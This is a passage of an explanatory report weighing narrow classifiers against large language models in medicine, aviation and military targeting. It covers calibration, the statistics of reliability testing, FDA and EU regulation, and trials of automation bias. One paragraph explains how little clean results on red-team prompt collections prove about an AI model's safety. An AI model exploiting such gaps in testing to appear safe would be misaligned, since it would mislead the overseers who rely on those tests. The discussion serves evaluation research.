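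The difference matters to anyone who wants to check only the doubtful outputs. If 200 of an LLM's 1,000 summaries contain an error and staff have time to check 300, they will find about 60 of the errors by choosing at random. If the 300 summaries with the lowest confidence ratings included 70% of the errors, staff would find 140 by checking those. A model that gave every summary a confidence rating of 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but staff would still find only about 60 errors because the ratings wouldn't show which summaries to check.

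Poor test questions can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct, high-confidence answer counts as an error if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, calibration improved more than any other measure.

*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) found less encouraging results for smaller models. It asked two versions of Google's Gemma, one of them trained on medical text, to find the sentences in 50 clinical trial reports that met each item of a reporting checklist. Both were markedly overconfident, particularly when the prompt told them to play an expert auditor. The study's strict test of whether a sentence matched the experts' choice lowered the measured accuracy and probably exaggerated the overconfidence. Still, a prompt that makes an LLM sound like a specialist may make its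 stated confidence less useful.

Asking a model to rate itself is crude, and better methods exist. Researchers can examine the token probabilities, have another LLM judge the work, or train a separate program to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because most customers of closed models have no access to token probabilities or the model's internal calculations, and a judge adds cost and delay.

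### Predicting failure from the task

Users might predict errors better from the features of a task than from the model's confidence. In *HalluLens*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet fabricated more often on obscure subjects, defined as those whose Wikipedia pages had few links leading to them. On GAIA, every model's accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. An officer could reasonably trust an LLM more on a famous tank than on a prototype, and more on a single lookup than on a chain of six lookups.

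These tendencies do not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-405B had about the same error rate on famous and obscure subjects because it declined to answer more of the obscure questions. Saukkoriipi and colleagues also found, using Finnish cancer records, that one model can reliably answer a question that another usually gets wrong.

A program can combine such features more systematically. Developers record the demands of each past task, such as the number of steps or the obscurity of the subject, and whether the LLM succeeded. They then train a classifier on these records to estimate the LLM's chance of success on a new task. A hospital could send a question to a person whenever this estimate is below 95%. The estimate would be similar to a task-specific classifier's score, and producing it would not require access to the LLM's internal calculations.

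But the predictor would be a task-specific system, with the usual weaknesses. It needs labelled examples of the LLM's successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such predictors are specific to one model, so the hospital would have to collect the examples again for each new release, every few months. A predictor trained on questions about breast cancer could also be overconfident about questions on stroke.

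### Failing everywhere or here and there

Some evidence suggests that broadly trained models lose less accuracy in new conditions. In *DeLLiriuM*, the tuned LLM lost less accuracy than CatBoost on patients from outside databases. The Princeton agents also tolerated failed tools and new data formats, which supports the same conclusion. A conventional program that expects a column called "flight_number" may stop working if someone renames it "flightNumber", but an LLM usually treats the two names as equivalent.

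None of these tests involved a change as large as a new sensor or an enemy's camouflage. The delirium model was tuned for its task, so its result is weak evidence of how an untuned chatbot would behave. The format changes left the content of the data intact, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

If the advantage is real, it has to outweigh lower accuracy in familiar conditions. Take a narrow detector that is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 25% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and a general model that is right 85% of the time in both. If a share $u$ of cases is unfamiliar, the detector is more accurate on average as long as

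$$0.95\,(1-u) + 0.25\,u > 0.85$$

which means that $u$ must be below one in seven. A hospital with a stable stream of patients may stay below that for years. An army that moves from desert to forest can exceed it in a day.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether users will notice a system's errors. When a narrow system fails on nearly everything, checking a small sample of cases will expose the problem, and its users can switch it off. Epic's model failed less often, but its weakness was clear once researchers compared its alarms with patients' records, and hospitals could then replace or retune it. An LLM that is wrong in 15% of cases with no pattern gives its users no obvious point at which to stop relying on it. Its many correct answers also make people less inclined to check the next one.

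That favours the narrow system wherever the correct answer is soon known, as it is for sepsis, which doctors usually confirm or rule out within days. In war, the correct answer may take months to emerge, or never emerge. A detector that has stopped working can then produce thousands of wrong labels, all with high scores, before anyone finds out, and an enemy can cause this failure deliberately by using new netting. The general model's scattered errors would be less dangerous there, provided that it is more robust to the change. The public evidence doesn't establish this for military images.

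An army can reduce the risk from a narrow detector by deciding beforehand where to use it. If its developers trained it on daylight images from one sensor, software can block it at night or when the sensor changes, without anyone having to check whether a particular label is right. Such a rule is much harder to write for an LLM whose errors can't be predicted from the weather, the sensor or the apparent difficulty of the question.

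## Can either kind of system be tested well enough?

Blocking a detector at night or on an unfamiliar sensor limits it to the conditions in which its developers tested it. This helps only if the tests provided good evidence of how it performs there. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of test cases, and the arithmetic is the same for a classifier, an LLM or the software that lands an aircraft.

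### What a clean test proves

If a system fails on a share $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of passing $n$ tests without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Testers usually want to know the highest failure rate $p$ at which a system would still pass all $n$ tests at least 5% of the time. Setting the probability of a clean result, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1% of cases, but can't claim a lower failure rate with the same confidence.

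The table shows how many clean tests each claim requires, and how long a hospital would take to collect them from 50 new patients a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at 50 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the hospital would need about 4,700 patients to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

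A small test can make a system look much better than it is. The missile-site detector's 100% recall in China is based on only 16 known sites. A detector that misses 17% of sites would still find all 16 about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a miss rate that high.

LLM safety tests have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public collections of harmful prompts, which testers use to check whether a model will produce harmful output. A model that does so once in 1,000 prompts would pass one 313-prompt collection without a failure 73% of the time. Even a clean result on the largest collection, which has 2,100 prompts, shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 701. Seven of the eight collections are large enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100.

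### A billion hours

This method cannot practically confirm that a system meets aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

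Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why regulators set such strict targets. If one critical system fails on average once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also show that a record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing.

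Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run another long test.

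Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible through simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this but note that testers must then trust the simulator and the program that decides which answers are correct. They still think some requirements are too strict for anyone to show that a system meets them before it enters service. They never set one numerical limit for all software, though other researchers have often attributed one to them. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, writing from the UK's defence laboratory, is somewhat more optimistic. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

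These limits apply to both kinds of AI system, but they rarely matter yet, because neither is anywhere near that reliable. A detector that misses 3% of launchers will reveal its weakness in a test with a few hundred launchers. To estimate a failure rate $\hat p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, testers need roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\hat p}{d^2}$$

cases, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). If an army requires a miss rate below 5% and the detector appears to miss about 3%, a margin of one percentage point would settle the matter, and $n$ is about 1,150 launchers. Finding 1,150 launchers to photograph may be difficult, but it doesn't take centuries.

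### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle and that their results are independent. It also assumes that someone knows the correct answers and that the system doesn't change after the test.

Statistical testing doesn't assume that the system is deterministic. Butler and Finelli point out that even ordinary software fails at random, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. An LLM that samples its tokens adds a second source of randomness, and testers can measure the combined failure rate. But running one prompt 3,000 times doesn't count as 3,000 tests, since it gives no information about other prompts.

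A classifier with one type of input and a fixed version can meet these conditions approximately. The missile-site detector accepts only satellite images of a known resolution, and its weights don't need to change. Testers can choose squares of ground at random and have analysts label them. They still have to make sure the test images are independent, because thirty photographs of the same launcher on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

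Getting a test sample that matches the conditions of use is harder. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that no method could predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Hospitals had this problem with Epic's sepsis model, but they can repeat the test on their own patients, who will probably resemble next month's patients. Armies can't rely on such a resemblance because enemies change their camouflage, so a test result for either kind of system can become invalid without warning.

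An LLM with an open prompt box has the same problem in peacetime. If a tester writes 3,000 questions and the LLM answers them all correctly, the rule of three applies only to questions that the same tester would write. A doctor on a night shift will write different ones, with abbreviations and missing facts, and may paste in half a patient's record.

A hospital can test an open-ended LLM once people are using it, by saving their questions, picking some at random and having doctors check the answers. This gives a sound estimate of the error rate for that period. The estimate becomes outdated when staff start using the LLM for something new or when the provider changes the model. At 50 cases a day, a hospital needs 60 days to collect 3,000 cases, so if the provider releases a new version every two months, each test will finish just as the tested version is replaced.

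### Freezing the task, the prompt and the version

A hospital can avoid much of this by restricting the LLM. Suppose it uses the model only to read referral letters and report whether the patient has a penicillin allergy. The software inserts each letter into a fixed prompt, accepts only "yes", "no" or "not stated", and always calls the same version of the model. Staff can't enter any other text. The hospital can then draw 3,000 past letters at random, have pharmacists label them and count the model's errors, as it would for a classifier.

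Freezing the task helps more than freezing the version. Once the hospital has the labelled letters, it can run a new version of the model on all of them in an afternoon and let a simple program count the errors. Updates are then a manageable nuisance. (If staff keep adjusting the prompt until it passes the same 3,000 letters, they will gradually fit it to those letters, so they should hold some back.)

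This doesn't work nearly as well for free text. If the LLM writes a summary of each letter, every summary may contain dozens of facts, and a new version will word them differently. Someone has to check them again after each update. That checker will also miss errors. If the checker catches a share $s$ of faulty summaries, a clean result on $n$ of them supports a limit of only about

$$\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

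With 3,000 summaries and a checker who catches half of the faulty ones, the limit is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Using another LLM as the checker speeds up the checking, but the hospital then has to test that LLM too.

Freezing an LLM also doesn't remove every difference between it and a classifier. A hospital that rents a closed model depends on the provider to keep the old version available. The hospital usually can't tell whether published test cases were in the training data, so it needs to test on private cases. Referral letters also vary more than images from a single scanner, so a random sample may contain few of the unusual cases that cause the worst errors.

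The restricted LLM has also lost most of the flexibility that made it attractive. Testing it on allergies doesn't help a doctor who wants to ask any question about any patient. However, the hospital needed thousands of labelled letters only to test the LLM, not to train it, and that may be enough reason to choose it for jobs that involve reading text.

### Aviation and European law

Aviation authorities can't verify the billion-hour target by testing, so they certify ordinary software largely by how engineers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini mocked the aviation software standard of the time, DO-178B, for requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting some other, insufficient proof. They also showed that a good process is weak evidence. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software in all $n$ earlier projects, and one knows nothing else, the chance that it will succeed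 again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 90% after eight successes.

Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that regulators are right to certify software without a statistical demonstration that it meets the reliability target, because nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which development practices work still requires evidence of how often the resulting systems fail.

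Machine learning makes this approach harder, because a network's behaviour comes from its data and not from requirements that an engineer can trace line by line. In 2024 both aviation authorities published non-binding plans for dealing with this. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that continue to learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper covers only models that are frozen before approval. Under this plan, developers would define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Developers of a runway detector can do this. An LLM with fixed weights is also frozen, but a general assistant has no comparable set of operating conditions to define.

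The EU's AI Act covers many more uses but is less specific. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to come with instructions that state their accuracy, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's targeting software.

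### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience with task-specific AI than with large language models. A study described in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counted 1,430 authorisations between 1995 and the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025. Most of these devices analyse medical images, which come in standard formats. The study didn't measure whether the devices help patients, and authorisation doesn't prove that they do.

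The FDA requires evidence that a device works for its intended use, which the manufacturer must state first. A design change requires new verification. Manufacturers can also agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they may make later and how they will test each one. Such a plan suits a classifier because its developers decide when to retrain it.

Whether the FDA has authorised any LLM-based device depends on what counts as one. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for the first medical software with LLMs that talk to patients. Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. But a spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none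 that used generative AI, which includes LLMs.

The FDA's records may explain the contradiction. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists UpDoc, which the agency cleared on 23 December 2025, as a drug dose calculator. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the app applies that rule. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose while the language model handles the conversation. The FDA may therefore have cleared a product that contains an LLM without regarding it as a generative AI device.

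FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the UpDoc app refers to a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. The FDA compared the app with an older insulin device and accepted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The summary lists no clinical study. Under the change control plan, every later modification must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all of its tests, and readings that arrive by a new route must exactly match manually entered ones. The changes listed in the summary don't include replacing the language model.

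This is a sensible way to divide the work, since engineers can test a dosing formula far more thoroughly than a conversation. But patients can report their blood sugar by voice. If the conversation software recorded 150 when a patient said 115, the formula would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The public summary doesn't give an error rate for this step, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the whole system is.

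The FDA has no rules yet for devices in which an LLM does more. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

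Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that these devices accept open-ended inputs, give different outputs to similar inputs and change when someone alters the model, the prompt or the safeguards. Testing every possible input isn't practical, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. It would then have to be shown to work in realistic conditions, for example in a shadow deployment, where it runs on real patients' data but nobody acts on its output.

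An exam can test doctors on a small part of medicine because a doctor who manages difficult cases can usually manage easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found that this is often untrue of LLMs, so a high exam score is weaker evidence of how an LLM will handle questions the exam didn't include. Shadow deployment is more convincing because its cases come from actual use.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. Manufacturers need a specification of what the device should do so that they can set the criteria for passing a test before they run it. Lenz's point is close to Khlaaf's objection that a general model has no defined task to test.

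The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests periodically and have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. This monitoring would catch common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 1% of outputs, the device will on average have produced about 100,000 outputs, including about 100 dangerous ones, by the time they first see a dangerous one.

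Updates would remain a problem, because many devices use another company's model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA asks separately about changes by the model's supplier, since the device's manufacturer may not control them. The agency has also suggested that suppliers could give it confidential information about their models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), sharing this information would not authorise a model for any medical use, and each device manufacturer would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective.

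### Thirty days at the Pentagon

While the FDA is considering whether to accept less evidence in advance, the US defence department has already decided to move faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the department's January 2026 strategy, which sets the 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models but leaves the details to later guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, except those Congress has written into law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the demand for deployment within a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but didn't name an office to check this or direct any money to it.

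The case for removing barriers is reasonable. Before software can run on a government network, officials have to certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. By then, a developer may have replaced a frontier model several times. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise much of the policy, think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. They would grant provisional security approval quickly and monitor the software afterwards, but keep a separate test of whether a model is accurate enough for its job.

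Littlewood and Strigini described an older justification for accepting more risk in military systems than in civilian ones. Advanced technology can protect troops from the enemy, so a simpler, more dependable design might get more of them killed. This justification is stronger for a missile warning system than for target selection, where a faulty output can kill civilians whom the technology does not protect.

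A 30-day deadline can leave enough time for a good test. If the Pentagon had 3,000 past cases with known answers, which no supplier had seen, it could run a new model on all of them within days. The difficulty is having the cases, and the people to run the test, ready before the model arrives. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office responsible for AI assurance began writing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff too. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, but the department missed the deadline for setting up each one.

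In practice, the department relies heavily on results from the companies that sell the models. Shoker and Dorsey add that companies' safety tests don't cover the laws of war or military decision support. They think a state should have to prove before deployment that its tools can operate within the law, rather than leaving the public to find evidence of harm afterwards.

Even rare errors matter when there are many targets. The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its campaign against Iran. A targeting system that had passed 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of almost 1 in 1,000, or about 13 wrong targets over those 38 days. Maven's published accuracy at identifying objects is about 60%, far below the roughly 99.9% implied by that failure rate. Nobody has published how many of its identifications were correct during the campaign.

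Using only narrow systems would not guarantee safety either. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry call the Patriot a mature, narrowly scoped system with decades of testing. It was running in a largely automatic mode. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that its operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held. Testing the software alone would not have shown how the crews would respond.

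## Does human review make up for the errors?

The Patriot crews had no way to question the sensor data, so having people at the controls didn't prevent the mistakes. To catch a machine's errors, a reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, and some sign of which outputs to doubt. A classifier's score affects all three differently than an LLM's explanation does.

### What the reviewer has to work with

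A reviewer can read a score in a second, which leaves nearly all of their time for the image, but an explanation takes longer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4's step-by-step explanations of radiology cases averaged 189 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would spend about 47 seconds reading one before checking anything.

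When a detector marks a launcher in a satellite image, the analyst can check the mark against the image itself, which is evidence the detector didn't produce. When an LLM summarises forty intelligence reports, its summary also determines which facts the analyst sees. To check it properly, the analyst has to read all forty reports, which is the work the LLM was supposed to save. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer more to a machine's output when it is harder to check independently.

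If the scores rank cases well, a reviewer has more reason to doubt a score of 0.55 than a score of 0.99. An LLM's text usually reads just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Wrong prompts from image readers

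The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showing that people can defer to a bare label too. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is, and gave their own ratings. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

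| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Each gap is measured against readings with correct suggestions, not unaided readings, so part of it reflects the help those suggestions gave. A real product might also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and on different images.

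*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a milder effect. Nine readers read 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI tool's markings and once without. On scans where the tool had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the markings but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that very experienced readers are immune, but as in the mammogram experiment, more experienced readers were less affected by the tool's errors.

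Visual explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch an AI system's errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from a deliberately biased AI system. The system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points despite providing explanations, which didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

### One classifier, with and without an LLM's explanation

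Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, came close to testing the effect of fluency directly. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A task-specific classifier gave advice on each photograph and was correct on ten. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence score, while others also saw an LLM's explanation of why the prediction made sense. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the advice.

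| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With an LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's explanations made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing the score alone, the explanations added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Because the classifier was right five times out of six, the average gain was still larger with explanations (7.7 points) than with the score alone (4.8 points). If people responded the same way to a worse classifier, the explanations would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 58%.

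Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from a photograph without a list of options. They conclude that experienced physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. But these physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much when the AI was wrong.

Both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. A hospital can therefore improve review, without changing the model, by asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

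### Doctors who received wrong LLM advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

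Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The flawed group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, doctors in the flawed group were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

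These doctors had 12.5 minutes per case and training in the weakness that the trial was testing. They could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial measured the harm from errors in the advice, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

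Showing doctors which answers to doubt seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

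The researchers gave the LLM something like a classifier's score. This may work less well in practice, because other LLMs may find planted errors more easily than errors they are prone to make themselves.

The effect of an LLM's explanation also depends on its form. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and left GPT-4's real errors in the advice they saw. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM, though they repeated GPT-4's diagnosis about 30% of the time when it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80% of cases, and they were not significantly more accurate overall than radiologists without an LLM.

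This result is hard to reconcile with *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which concludes from earlier work that almost all explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The radiologists may have been able to follow the steps and spot the faulty one, which a member of the public looking at a mole can't do. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, so the 30% is based on very few errors. It was also right more often in that format than in the others. On the cases where its output was equally good or bad in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

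### Assistance that reduced errors

Trials with planted errors measure how badly review can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, and the rest did not.

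With AI Consult, the LLM reviews the clinician's work instead of the clinician reviewing the LLM's. It runs in the background and checks each section of the patient's record when the clinician moves on to the next. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell signals advice that the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert must be acknowledged before the clinician can continue. The clinician makes every decision and has normally formed a view before the LLM's comment arrives, the order that worked better in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

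Independent physicians then read a sample of the records without knowing who the patients were. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from roughly 55% to 48%.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

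The evidence has limits. The physicians judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, so the tool may have helped them more than it would help specialists.

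Getting clinicians to use the tool also took work. In an earlier version, they had to click a button to ask for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. The new version helped more after Penda began to promote it actively. Penda also had to adjust the threshold to produce fewer red alerts, because too many of them wore clinicians out. Hospitals have had the same problem with sepsis models.

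*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematic reviews from 2026 found that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, but that effects vary widely and many of the studies are at risk of bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The doctors' notes in that trial showed no detectable sign that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments.

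Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but the trial shows that a person who reviews an LLM's output won't necessarily end up with the better of the two answers.

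### How soldiers respond to targeting advice

Khlaaf expects soldiers to accept what the machine recommends, but the few experiments on military personnel don't clearly support her. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better judged.

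*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could harm many bystanders. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. Explanations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

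Reviewers who distrust an algorithm don't necessarily catch its errors. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and a reviewer rejects half of all recommendations at random, the reviewer stops half of the errors on average, but about one in ten of the remaining recommendations is still wrong. Rejecting correct output can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

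Both experiments also gave people a single exercise with no enemy and no queue of further targets. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey. Their answers are evidence about soldiers' attitudes and training, but the survey did not reproduce the conditions of a targeting cell in its third week of war.

### Five thousand targets a day

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes two effects of decision support: it influences how people respond to recommendations, and it increases the scale and speed of targeting. The higher volume matters even if each reviewer is as careful as before.

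In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added LLMs, and 5,000 afterwards. She describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. His account fits automation bias well, but it is one man's experience and doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong.

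The military's goal is higher still, at 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. That pace leaves each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision. The director of the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis has said the system can already work at this rate, though he was counting dismissed targets as well as chosen ones.

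At 5,000 targets a day, 20 people on twelve-hour shifts would have just under three minutes for each. The doctors in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case and still missed many of the planted errors. Giving every target 12.5 minutes would take about 87 people.

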